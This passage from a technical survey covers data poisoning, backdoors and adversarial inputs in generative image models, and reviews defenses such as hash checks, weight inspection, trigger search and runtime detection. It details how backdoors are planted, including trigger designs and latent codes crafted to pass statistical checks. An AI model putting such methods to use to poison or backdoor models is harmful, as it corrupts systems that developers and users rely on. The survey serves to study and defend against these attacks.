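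These small numbers depend on how the developer trains the model. For the model trained from scratch, a successful attack needed about 2 poisoned images for every 100 clean images related to the concept, and the number needed grew in proportion to the clean data. LAION-Aesthetic has about 624,000 images related to dragons, so if the same ratio held at that scale, corrupting "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on the full set would take about 12,500 poisoned images.

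The other three models in the study had already learned each concept from nearly a million images on average. The poison worked on them because it arrived in an update of only 100,000 new images. So a developer who regularly updates a model with new images from the web is more exposed than the size of the original training set suggests. Later clean updates do not quickly undo the damage. An attack with 500 samples on Stable Diffusion 2 still succeeded 84 percent of the time after further training on 200,000 clean images.

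Rewording the prompt does not help much, because the damage spreads to related concepts. With 200 poisoned samples for one concept, the attack's success rate was 96 percent for that concept, 94 percent for its closest neighbors and 5 percent for distant ones. Poisoning "fantasy art" also corrupted the outputs of prompts for Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, even if they did not mention fantasy.

Shan and colleagues also attacked many concepts in one model at once. With 100 poisoned samples for each of 250 concepts, or 25,000 in total, the model's images were about as bad as those of a 2017 GAN, even for prompts that nobody had targeted. If the update contained the usual 100,000 clean images, a fifth of the data was poisoned, the same proportion needed to damage a classifier generally. The new result is therefore only that a few samples can ruin a single concept.

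None of the tested filters stopped the attack. Discarding images with unusually high training loss removed 47 percent of the poisoned samples, along with 10 percent of the clean ones. With 300 poisoned samples per concept, that left about 159, more than enough for the attack to work. A filter for mismatched captions did no better, although it caught 89 percent of the crude mislabeled samples while discarding the same share of clean ones. Replacing every caption with an automatic one also failed, because the captioning software often still described altered pictures of dogs as dogs.

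The filters' precision would be even lower on a real data set than in the published tests. Of the images the caption filter flagged, 63 percent were poisoned, but this figure depends on how common poisoned images were in the test. With 300 poisoned images among 100,000 clean ones, the same filter would flag about 141 poisoned images and 10,000 clean ones, a precision of 1.4 percent.

Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade to artists and companies as a deterrent against developers who scrape their work without permission. They released it as an app, which people downloaded 250,000 times in the first five days. Even a filter that caught every poisoned picture would serve the artists' purpose, since the developer would then leave their pictures out. A company that trains on pictures from the web may therefore collect poisoned samples from people who have never heard of it and have no interest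 in its model.

Adding samples to the training data is a less effective way to hide a target image in a GAN. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, mixed copies of the target into the training data. The copies had to make up at least 10 percent of the data before the GAN reproduced the target reasonably well, and at that level training became unstable. Ordinary GAN training also doesn't tie the target to a special input, so the target should appear in about 10 percent of the GAN's normal samples, where it would be easy to notice.

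### Altering the data set

An attacker who can edit the existing training data can teach the model a second task alongside the intended one. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues on a model that removes raindrops and snow from road pictures for self-driving cars. Such a model trains on pairs of pictures showing the same scene with and without rain. Ding and colleagues added a red traffic light at a random place in the rainy picture and a green one at the same place in the clean picture. The trained model removed the rain as intended and also turned red lights green.

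They then tied this behavior to a trigger by using two kinds of altered pairs. The light changed from red to green in pairs whose input contained the trigger, and stayed red in the others. The pairs without the trigger are important for hiding the attack because they teach the model to leave traffic lights unchanged when the trigger is absent. A tester who suspects the traffic lights and tries a few hundred of them without the trigger would find nothing wrong.

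An overall image quality score might not reveal even the version without a trigger, because a traffic light covers few pixels. An assessor with the training pairs can subtract each input from its target and look for differences that do not resemble rain. Someone who downloads only the finished model cannot do this.

### Controlling the training process

Salem and colleagues' BAAAN attack changes the training procedure itself. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the trigger for a VAE is a colored square in the top left corner of the input image. Most training batches use the normal loss, but in a few, the attacker adds the square to the inputs and trains the model to output a chosen target image instead of reconstructing the input.

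A GAN generator has no input image, so Salem and colleagues put the trigger in the latent code by setting its last value to −100. They trained the generator against two discriminators. The usual one, $D$, compares its normal outputs with real data, while $D_{\text{bd}}$ compares its outputs for triggered codes with the attacker's target data. The generator's updates push up the quantity

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{\text{bd}}(G(z_{\text{bd}}))]$$

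where $z$ is a normal code and $z_{\text{bd}}$ a code with the trigger. The generator scores well only if it satisfies both discriminators, so it learns to produce normal samples for normal codes and target samples for triggered ones.

A simple range check would catch this trigger. Under the usual standard normal distribution, a value as low as −100 has a probability of about $10^{-2174}$. The owner can reject any code with a value beyond ±6. If each code has 100 values, this would wrongly reject about one legitimate code in five million. The check must be in software that the attacker cannot change or bypass.

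A range check on a code's values would miss a trigger with ordinary values. For example, a code of 100 zeros passes the range check but fails a check on length, because a code of 100 values drawn from the standard normal distribution almost always has a length close to 10. If the attacker draws the trigger from that same distribution, neither check can distinguish it from any other code.

Rawat and colleagues developed attacks that work with such triggers. They define two goals. Fidelity means that the generator produces the attacker's target when it receives the trigger, and stealth means that it behaves normally otherwise. Their loss combines the two:

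$$L = L_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda \left\| G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}} \right\|^2$$

Here $G^*$ is the backdoored generator, $x_{\text{target}}$ the target and $\lambda$ the weight on fidelity. In their experiments, any weight between 1 and 100 worked. They used this loss in three ways:

- **TrAIL** trains a generator from scratch, with the ordinary training loss as the stealth term. The attacker needs the training data.
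- **ReD** starts from a copy of a clean generator and retrains it. The stealth term is the squared difference between the outputs of the copy and the original on normal codes.
- **ReX** leaves the original weights unchanged, adds new neurons and trains only those. It uses the same stealth term as ReD.

ReD and ReX need far less access than BAAAN and TrAIL. They require neither the training data nor the original training algorithm, so anyone who can download a public generator can plant a backdoor in it and upload it again.

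Rawat and colleagues tested the attacks on GANs with 100 latent values. The table shows results for a model that generates handwritten digits, with an icon of a devil's face as the target. All distances are measured from that icon and squared, so a small value means the output resembles it. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) means better normal samples.

| Generator | Distance when given the trigger | FID of normal samples | Closest of 1 million random samples | Closest output found by search |
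| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | n/a | 7.68 | 1,820 | 821 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 9.71 | 1,824 | 0.081 |
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.88 | 882 | 0.098 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 7.04 | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 6.98 | 1,814 | 816 |

Every attack reproduced the icon almost perfectly, and the quality of normal samples hardly changed. The ReD and ReX generators even had slightly better FIDs than the clean one, so a good FID is not evidence that a generator has no backdoor. ReD and ReX also worked with a trigger of 100 zeros and with one in which every value was 100, but TrAIL did not. With the trigger of zeros, TrAIL's FID on the digits rose to 278.

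Rawat and colleagues attacked StyleGAN, which generates 1024 by 1024 pixel photographs of faces, to show that the threat extends beyond small models. Training StyleGAN takes more than 41 days on one high-end graphics processor, but planting the backdoor took less than one day. They first searched for internal values that made the unmodified image-producing part of StyleGAN output a stop sign. Then they replaced one layer with a larger one and trained the new layer to produce these values when it received the trigger. The output was a recognizable stop sign with some visible flaws. The attack changed pixels in normal faces by just over 2 percent on average and added 18 percent more parameters to the model.

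The attacker still needs a way to get the trigger into the generator, which can be difficult if the firm draws the latent codes itself. Rawat and colleagues point out that the attacker can publish the model with sample code that sets the random number generator to a fixed starting value. Anyone who copies this code will draw the same latent codes in the same order, and one of them can be the trigger. They also argue that a backdoor may harm a firm even if the trigger never occurs, because once the backdoor became known, the firm would have to check everything it had made with the model.

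### Backdoors in diffusion models

In a diffusion model, the attacker can tie a trigger to a target through the noise-prediction loss. *GoodDiffusion* (2026), a paper on copyright protection, gives the general form:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1 - \pi)\, L_{\text{clean}} + \pi\, L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

Both terms are denoising losses. The clean term uses ordinary training pairs, while the poisoned term uses inputs containing a trigger $k$, with the attacker's target image as the desired output. Here $\pi$ is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned.

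For a model that generates from pure noise, the trigger can be a pattern in the starting noise. The attacker then needs a noising process that begins with the target image and ends with noise that contains the pattern. One formula that does this is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_{\text{target}} + (1 - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\, k + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Without the middle term, this is the ordinary noising formula. At the start, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 1 and only the target image is present. By the last step, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0, which leaves the trigger plus noise. The attacker also changes what the network is trained to predict, so that each denoising step removes a little of the trigger along with the noise. When a user starts from ordinary noise, the model follows the clean process it learned from the other term of the loss.

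According to *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), an attack called BadDiffusion was the first to show that data poisoning can plant a backdoor in a diffusion model without prompts. The term "data poisoning" can be misleading here, because Shan and colleagues note that the earlier backdoor attacks they reviewed required control of the denoising steps or the training loss, and one of them needed poison in half of the data set. *Backdoor Sentinel* also cites an analysis called VillanDiffusion, in which backdoors kept working across different samplers and noise schedules, so switching to a faster sampler is not a defense.

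Later attacks require less training. Some patterns in the starting noise happen to move a clean model's output slightly toward the attacker's target, and *TooBad* (2026) searches for the best such pattern before any poisoning. Training then only has to strengthen an existing tendency, which cut the time needed to plant the backdoor by a factor of about ten. The EvilEdit attack needs no training or data because it directly changes a small number of parameters in the cross-attention layers.

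If a model accepts both text and images, a backdoor trigger can be in the text, the image, or both. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) notes that evaluations usually report only how often the combined trigger works. An assessor with a suspected trigger should test its text and image parts separately, because one of them may be enough to activate the backdoor.

### Damage without the trigger

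In the Rickrolling attack, the attacker fine-tunes only the text encoder. The attacker trains it to give prompts that contain a trigger character nearly the same representation as prompts for the target, such as black-and-white photographs, and to keep the old representation for all other prompts.

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that the attacker does not fully achieve the second aim. They applied the attack to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used prompts without the trigger, 120 asking for black-and-white pictures in various words and 120 with neutral wording such as "photo". For each prompt, they generated pictures with both the clean and the backdoored encoder from the same random seed. The backdoored model sometimes produced color images when the prompt asked for black and white, so the attack had damaged the style it was meant to produce.

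The shift in a prompt's representation was measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two encoders' outputs. On average, this shift was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. For a similar attack that targeted blurry pictures, the ratio was 3.2. A separate CLIP model scored how well the images matched their prompts. Earlier work had reported a small average drop in this score, from about 0.30 to 0.28. For the black-and-white prompts, drops reached 0.10, or about a third, while the scores for neutral prompts stayed almost the same. An average over many subjects hides this damage because few test prompts ask for black-and-white pictures.

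Chen and Zhu attribute the pattern to competition between the two aims. The target's representation barely moves, but the encoder has to fit all the prompts with a trigger around it. This distorts the surrounding region along a few directions and affects prompts with similar meanings.

This damage does not always appear. When the target was a dog, image scores did not differ significantly between prompts about dogs and other prompts ($p = 0.83$). Chen and Zhu report severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts, but their figures barely support this. At the 5 percent quantile, the score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for other prompts, and at the 1 percent quantile, the other prompts did slightly worse. They also found little damage from textual inversion, in which the attacker trains only the representation of one new word and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. An encoder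 that passes this test may therefore still contain a backdoor.

Removing the trigger may not repair the encoder. The T2IShield defense edits the trigger's representation until it resembles that of an empty prompt. Chen and Zhu argue that this leaves prompts without the trigger as distorted as before. They suggest retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts.

### Checking where the files came from

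The easiest check is to compare each file with a trusted original. If a system is supposed to use a published text encoder without changes, the assessor can compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the official version's hash. This check would detect Rickrolling, ReD, ReX and EvilEdit even if the assessor doesn't know the trigger, provided the official version is itself clean.

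A developer who downloads training images from a list of web addresses can also check each image against its hash, if the list includes one, and reject any that someone has replaced since the hashes were recorded. This check cannot detect images that were already poisoned at that point, as Nightshade images may be.

If the supplier has legitimately fine-tuned the encoder, the hashes will differ anyway. The assessor can then run many prompts through both versions and look for groups of related prompts whose representations changed much more than the rest. Such a group may reveal the attacker's target, although legitimate fine-tuning on a particular style could cause a similar shift.

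### Inspecting the weights

An assessor who has the model's files should first inspect its structure. The simplest backdoor for a generator is a second network that produces the output whenever the input matches the trigger. Rawat and colleagues note that this gives the attacker perfect fidelity and stealth, so no number of normal samples can reveal it. But the extra branch is easy to see in the model's code. A customer who can use the model only through an online interface cannot find it.

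Other warning signs include:

- far more parameters than similar models have;
- large blocks of zeros in the weight matrices, which suggest that two groups of neurons work separately;
- unusually large bias values, which an extreme trigger such as −100 may require;
- neurons that stay inactive for all normal inputs;
- layers that block or distort gradients, which can defeat a later search for the trigger.

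The blocks of zeros exposed ReX in the small models, but the weights of the new layer in StyleGAN looked normal. The 18 percent increase in StyleGAN's parameters would be suspicious only to someone who knew the size of the original model.

### Sampling and searching for the trigger

The assessor can also generate many random samples and look for strange ones. If the trigger is a region that makes up one millionth of the latent distribution, the probability of hitting it at least once in $N$ independent samples is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$.

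| Random samples | Chance of at least one hit |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 95.0% |

A test with 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss a backdoor trigger that users hit by accident about once in a million images. A company that sells ten million images a year should still expect about ten customers to hit it. In a test with three million samples, a person viewing one image per second would need almost 35 days without a break, so in practice software must pick out the suspicious ones.

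Real triggers can be much smaller. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that affects the output only if all 128 values of the latent code are positive. A random sample meets this condition with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. In their experiments, a million random samples from a backdoored generator usually came no closer to the target than samples from a clean one. Sampling can find a badly made backdoor, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted one.

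A directed search is far more powerful. The assessor chooses an image that the attacker might have hidden, starts from a random latent code, and uses gradients to change the code until the output resembles the image as closely as possible. In the table of attacks on the digit model, this search found the icon in the BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD generators. It failed for ReX, whose closest output was about as far from the icon as the clean generator's. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the separate groups of neurons leave the search without a useful gradient. They found that maximizing the activity of the added neurons works better, but the assessor would have to know which neurons those are.

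The search also requires a guess about the target. A firm can try obvious candidates, such as pornographic images or a competitor's logo, but cannot try everything. It should run the same search on a generator known to be clean, to learn how closely a harmless model can match the target. It should also search only over the codes that users can supply, because a search over StyleGAN's internal values can produce a stop sign even in the clean model. Rawat and colleagues used such a search to prepare their attack.

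### Trying to remove a backdoor

Two standard defenses for classifiers failed when Ding and colleagues tried them on their traffic light attack. One of them, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model on clean data. It assumes the backdoor depends on neurons with no other use. According to Sun and colleagues, the pruned model still changed the lights, produced worse images and required more computation. A likely reason is that recoloring part of a picture and removing rain from it rely on many of the same neurons.

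Activation clustering records the outputs of a hidden layer and looks for separate groups of normal and triggered inputs. Ding and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart in two kinds of plot, even with equal numbers of normal and triggered inputs. The method also needed 40 gigabytes of memory for 800 image pairs, because the hidden layers of an image-producing model are large.

Rawat and colleagues recommend training a suspicious generator to keep reproducing its own outputs on normal codes, in the hope that it will lose its learned response to the trigger. This doesn't require the original training data. But the objective doesn't directly penalize the hidden behavior, and the lasting damage from Nightshade shows that a model can stay corrupted even after further training on clean data. If a trusted copy of the model exists, replacing the suspicious one is safer than trying to repair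 it.

### Detecting triggers in use

Work from 2026 looks for signs of a backdoor while a diffusion model generates an image. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares ordinary prompts with versions that contain a trigger, tracking the cross-attention, the latent grid and the predicted noise through the denoising steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, generation from triggered prompts deviated from the normal course under five attacks, including Rickrolling, EvilEdit and one that uses a LoRA adapter. *Backdoor Sentinel* checks whether the predicted noise stays consistent from step to step.

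With this approach, the owner does not have to guess the target image. It also covers backdoors in different components, since all of them must eventually affect the denoising process. However, the detector can find a backdoor only when the prompt contains the trigger. A firm that runs it on ordinary prompts before release can measure its false alarm rate but cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor.

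## Testing the response to adversarial inputs

A model can produce unwanted outputs even if nobody has tampered with its training. An attacker who controls the input may find an image, a latent code or a prompt that leads to a wrong or forbidden result. To measure this risk, testers run the same search and record how much they had to change the input.

### The attacker's objective

In most of these attacks, the attacker minimizes a sum that Sun and colleagues write as

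$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{reg}}$$

The adversarial term $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the result is from what the attacker wants, and the regularization term $L_{\text{reg}}$ measures how far the input is from a legitimate one. Increasing $\lambda$ makes the input harder to notice but may make the attack less effective. The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and follows the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input, which usually requires white-box access.

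Both terms depend on a choice of distance:

- The pixel distance between the output and a target image is small only if the model reproduces that particular picture, including its layout and colors.
- The distance between latent codes is small if the encoder represents the altered input like the target. The attacker then relies on the decoder to turn similar codes into similar pictures.
- A classifier's loss is small if the classifier assigns the result to the target class, so any picture of a zero will do.
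- For an altered image, the regularization term is usually the length of the perturbation, meaning the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels.
- For an altered latent code, it can measure how far the code's statistics are from those of a random code.

Pixel distances are a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance, although hardly anyone would see the difference.

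### A linear encoder

Suppose an encoder computes one latent mean from two pixel values, $\mu = w \cdot x$, and an attacker wants to shift that mean by 2. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the mean by $w \cdot \delta$. For a given length, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$, so the smallest perturbation that works is

$$\delta = \frac{2w}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{2}{\|w\|}$$

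With weights (0.6, 0.8), which have length 1, the attacker needs the perturbation (1.2, 1.6), of length 2. With weights (3, 4), which have length 5, the attacker needs only the perturbation (0.24, 0.32), of length 0.4.

Small changes add up when there are many pixels. If an encoder takes 784 pixels as input and gives each a weight of 0.1, an attacker who changes every pixel by about 0.026 can shift the mean by 2. Achieving the same shift with a single pixel would require changing it by 20.

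Near any one image, a real, nonlinear encoder behaves approximately like a linear encoder whose weights are the gradient at that image.

### Three attacks on a VAE's input

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a sender and a receiver who save bandwidth by sharing a VAE. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker with a copy of the VAE publishes an adversarial picture of a kitten. When the sender transmits it, the receiver sees a request for money instead. The same could happen to a surveillance system that compresses its video before analyzing it.

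They compared three attacks:

1. In the classifier attack, the attacker trains a classifier on the latent codes, then alters the picture until the classifier reports the target class.
2. In the VAE loss attack, the attacker alters the picture until its reconstruction matches the reconstruction of a target picture. This requires running the decoder at every step.
3. In the latent attack, the attacker alters the picture until its latent code is close to the target's.

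The table gives results for a VAE-GAN, a VAE that also trains against a discriminator to produce sharper images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. The size of the change is the perturbation's length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, so changes to images of different sizes can be compared.

| Attack | Change, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 images | Change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 images |
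| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 0.120 | 277 | 0.032 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 0.131 | 734 | 0.043 | 895 |
| Latent | 0.105 | 236 | 0.051 | 242 |

The small changes to SVHN images are misleading because two of the attacks rarely or never worked on that dataset. Kos and colleagues found no value of $\lambda$ at which the classifier attack succeeded, and only about 5 of 100 reconstructions from the VAE loss attack could pass for the target digit, a zero. About 85 could with the latent attack. On MNIST, the VAE loss and latent attacks did equally well. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the VAE loss attack gave better results with slightly smaller changes to the images.

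Testers need to look at the reconstruction. On MNIST, the classifier attack fooled the attached classifier every time, but many of the altered images did not decode into the target digit. The classifier sometimes assigned high confidence to codes unlike any in its training data, and the decoder turned those codes into implausible images.

Kos and colleagues scored many attacks automatically by decoding each altered picture, encoding the result again and classifying the new code. They counted separately how often the digit changed at all and how often it changed to the target digit. The two rates can differ a lot. For example, attacks targeting a 4 often produced something that looked like a 5.

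People should also look at the altered inputs. In a sample of 12 latent attacks on SVHN, 11 decoded to the target digit, zero, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero. Random noise of the same size as the perturbation is a useful control. On MNIST, such noise hardly affected the reconstructions, which shows that the direction of the change matters more than its size.

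### The trade-off between distortion and success

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, found VAEs much harder to attack than classifiers. They altered each input to bring its latent code closer to the target's, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and tried 100 values of $\lambda$ for each pair of original and target pictures. Changes of the size typical in attacks on classifiers left the reconstructions almost untouched. To bring a reconstruction closer to the target, they had to distort the input roughly in proportion, until the altered picture's code matched the target's.

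The same proportionality exists inside classifiers, but the last layer obscures it by converting a raw score, called a logit, into a probability. As the logit rises steadily from −5 to 5, the probability rises from 0.7 to 99.3 percent, with most of the increase near the middle, so the label flips suddenly. A VAE has no such final step, so an attack stopped halfway usually produces a partly changed picture.

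Because these attacks have no natural threshold for success, a tester should report the whole trade-off between distorting the input and getting close to the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) plots the distance between output and target against the distortion of the input, then takes the area under the curve, scaled so that a score close to 100 means the attack achieved almost nothing. The table shows scores averaged over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. DRAW is a VAE that builds up an image in steps, here 16, using attention to work on one part at a time.

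| Model | Resistance when matching latent codes | Resistance when matching outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW without attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW with attention | 95 | 47 |

Even against the weaker models, no attack reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

These results help settle a disagreement about which distance to use. Tabacof and colleagues had tried to match the output directly but only blurred it. Kos and colleagues replied that this sounded similar to their VAE loss attack, which they had found very successful, and that the earlier paper did not give its exact setup. Both were partly right, because matching outputs can work, but the VAE loss attack mostly failed on SVHN.

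Which attack is more effective also depends on the data set. For the simple and convolutional VAEs, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found that matching latent codes was more effective on MNIST, about equally effective on SVHN and less effective on CelebA. Kos and colleagues' results on faces are consistent with this. The choice of attack matters most for DRAW with attention, which looks almost immune if the tester matches only latent codes. Testers should run both attacks and judge the model by its lower score.

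Anyone implementing the latent attack from the survey by Sun and colleagues should check the sign of the regularization term. The survey's formula subtracts the distance from the original picture, which would reward conspicuous changes, whereas Tabacof and colleagues' own formula adds it.

### Latent variance and smoothing defenses

The linear example left out the random draw of the latent code, whose spread is the encoder's standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the decoder produces a dog for codes below 1 and a cat for codes above 1. A picture of a dog has a latent mean of 0, which the attacker has shifted to 2.

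| $\sigma$ | Chance of a cat before the attack | Chance of a cat after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |

With a standard deviation of 4, the attack barely changes how often the model reconstructs dogs as cats, but the model already makes this error on 40 percent of unaltered dog images. A tester should therefore always report the quality of ordinary reconstructions alongside robustness.

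Attackers can also reduce the latent variance. Yang and colleagues, whose work Sun and colleagues describe, suspected that many attacks failed because the latent codes were random. They added a penalty that steers the search toward altered inputs with a small latent variance. The attack then worked with smaller perturbations, although the search became harder. A model that has a large variance on ordinary pictures may therefore have a small one on altered pictures.

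Smoothing defenses make the encoder and decoder respond less sharply to small changes. This sharpness is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify the distance between two inputs. For the linear encoder, it is the length of the weight vector. If the encoder's constant is 2 and the decoder's is 3, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the reconstruction by at most 0.6, ignoring the random draw. Both networks matter, because halving the encoder's weights doesn't help if the decoder's weights double to compensate.

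*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto et al., 2021) derives a bound on the smallest perturbation that can change a VAE's reconstruction by more than an allowed amount. It controls the model's Lipschitz constants during training to guarantee a level of robustness chosen in advance. The resulting models also withstood actual attacks better than standard VAEs.

Latent variance is connected to smoothness because a decoder trained on noisy codes must give similar outputs for neighboring codes to reconstruct its inputs well. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021), a mathematical analysis of this effect, concludes that developers can adjust the encoder's variance to improve robustness. However, its argument shows only that more variance reduces a lower bound on the decoder's Lipschitz constant, which allows a smoother decoder but doesn't guarantee one.

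Because the output is random, a tester also has to decide how often it must stay close to the undisturbed reconstruction. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) calls a model $r$-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to fall within a distance $r$ of the undisturbed one. A model can meet this definition even if 49 percent of draws fall outside that distance. Decoding many draws and reporting the share that fall outside $r$ is more informative.

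The survey by Sun and colleagues describes three other defenses:

- Double backpropagation adds the gradient of the reconstruction with respect to the input to the training loss. In the linear example, this would favor the weights (0.6, 0.8) over (3, 4).
- Willetts and colleagues penalized statistical dependence between the latent coordinates in a VAE with several layers of latent codes. Both its robustness and its reconstructions improved.
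- RoCGAN, for GANs that translate one image into another, adds a second path during training that encodes target images and reproduces them. Both paths share a decoder, which keeps outputs closer to realistic images.

### Choosing the latent code

An attacker manipulates a GAN generator through its latent code. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) considers a web service that accepts codes from users and stores the resulting pictures. An attacker who has the generator's parameters wants the service to display an offensive picture that it was never meant to produce. Before running the generator, the owner tests whether each code looks like a random draw.

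To pass the test, the attacker keeps the code's moments close to those of the prior. The $i$-th moment is the average of the code's values after raising each one to the power $i$. For a standard normal distribution, the first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The regularization term is

$$\rho(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \left( \mu_i - \tilde\mu_i(z) \right)^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the prior's moment, $\tilde\mu_i(z)$ the code's and $\omega_i$ a weight. A code of 100 values that contains a single −100, like the BAAAN trigger, has a second moment of about 101 instead of 1, so the penalty rules it out.

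The target pictures were 128 images of faces, shoes, handwritten characters and everyday objects, from data sets that the generators had not trained on. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 with 512 latent values reproduced them with an average squared error of 0.0037 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the penalty that makes the codes look random, the error was 0.0027, so the penalty made the reproductions only slightly less accurate. With only 100 latent values, the error rose to 0.0106.

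Between 99 and 100 percent of the crafted codes passed the test, which is suspiciously high because the test was set to reject 5 percent of genuine codes. The chance that 128 genuine codes would all pass is about 0.14 percent. An owner who receives many codes from one user could look for an unusually high pass rate, but an attacker may need only one code.

The attack failed against generators trained on digits with colored backgrounds, which did not reproduce the targets. Errors were generally lower for generators trained on more varied pictures, but one GAN design resisted the attack even after training on CIFAR-10. Pasquini and colleagues suspect its architecture was the reason. Letting the owner choose the class of picture, such as "truck", did not prevent the attack.

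The simplest defense is for the owner to draw the codes on their own server. If customers need to control the code, for example to edit a face, the owner should check the finished picture, since an attacker can easily pass a test of the code alone.

### Large changes that leave the output the same

An attacker may also want an input that looks completely different from the original but produces nearly the same output. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, altered MNIST digits until they were meaningless to a human. The average change was 0.611 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the reconstructions differed by only 0.059, less than the VAE's ordinary reconstruction error of 0.099. On CelebA, two face recognition programs still matched the reconstructions to the same person.

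The attack uses the usual objective with a negative $\lambda$, which rewards distance from the original input. This works because a large change to the input can leave the latent mean unchanged. For example, if the linear encoder has weights (3, 4), the perturbation (4, −3) does not change the latent mean because $3 \cdot 4 - 4 \cdot 3 = 0$, and neither does a perturbation a thousand times as long in the same direction.

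Smoothing does not help against this attack, because it limits how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input, and the attack uses changes that hardly affect the output. An encoder that compresses pictures has to ignore many such changes. Someone could upload an image that looks like harmless noise to a moderator but that the decoder turns into a recognizable picture. A service that checks uploads should also check their reconstructions.

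### Perturbations that protect pictures

Text-to-image systems that edit pictures also have an image encoder, so the attacks on VAEs apply to them. People can use these attacks to protect their pictures. Sun and colleagues describe an early example in which Yeh and colleagues altered the input pictures of image-translation GANs, which can create deepfakes, to push the output away from the normal result.

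For a latent diffusion model, the owner can aim at the image encoder $E$ or at the denoiser. To attack the encoder, they minimize

$$\| E(x + \delta) - z_{\text{target}} \|^2$$

while keeping the change $\delta$ small. This is the latent attack again. If the target is the code of a plain gray picture, the model receives almost nothing of the original to edit. To attack the denoiser, the owner instead looks for a small change that makes the usual noise-prediction loss on the altered picture as large as possible. They can also run several denoising steps and push the final image toward a chosen target, but this takes much more memory because the gradient has to pass through every step.

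PhotoGuard is designed to prevent unwanted edits of photographs. One version attacks the encoder, and another works through the denoising process. Glaze shifts the features of an artwork toward a different style, so that a model fine-tuned on it learns the wrong style. Mist combines attacks on the encoder and the denoiser. These tools protect particular pictures or styles, whereas Nightshade is designed to damage a model's ability to generate a whole concept.

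The argument for such tools is that artists cannot control who downloads the pictures they publish online. A perturbation can work without the developer's cooperation, which a request not to train on the pictures requires, and even imperfect protection makes copying harder.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando et al., 2024) tested Glaze, Mist and a third tool against people who process the protected pictures before training on them. It found that simple, widely available techniques, such as upscaling, substantially weakened the protection, and that none of the tools reliably prevented style mimicry. *LightShed* (2025) uses a more specialized method, a network trained to recognize and remove the changes that protection tools make.

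Glaze's developers have long said that it is not a permanent solution, and they updated it in response to the work by Hönig and colleagues. Shan, who led the development of Glaze and Nightshade, defends such tools as a deterrent that encourages AI companies to work with artists instead of taking their images. This is a reasonable defense of the tools' purpose, but it does not answer the main technical objection, which is that an artist has to choose a perturbation before publishing a picture, while someone who copies it can wait for a better removal method. Updating Glaze also does not protect copies that people have already downloaded.

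*VOID* (2026) makes stronger claims for a newer tool, a perturbation that greatly increases the variance of the encoder's latent codes. The paper tests it against an attacker who fine-tunes the encoder, decoder and denoiser to reproduce the protected picture, which is possible because that picture looks almost like the original. The fine-tuning stalled for over 70 steps. Adding a Kullback-Leibler penalty to reduce the variance sped it up, but the edited pictures were still severely blurred.

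The experiment needed about 79 gigabytes of memory on a single A100 graphics processor, which *VOID* considers a lot. Anyone can rent such a processor by the hour, so that would not stop a determined copier. More importantly, the attacker in this experiment changes the model but not the picture, so the result provides little evidence about attackers who clean the picture first. The result also comes from the tool's own developers. Artists should treat the protection as unproven until others have tried to remove it.

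### Small changes to a prompt

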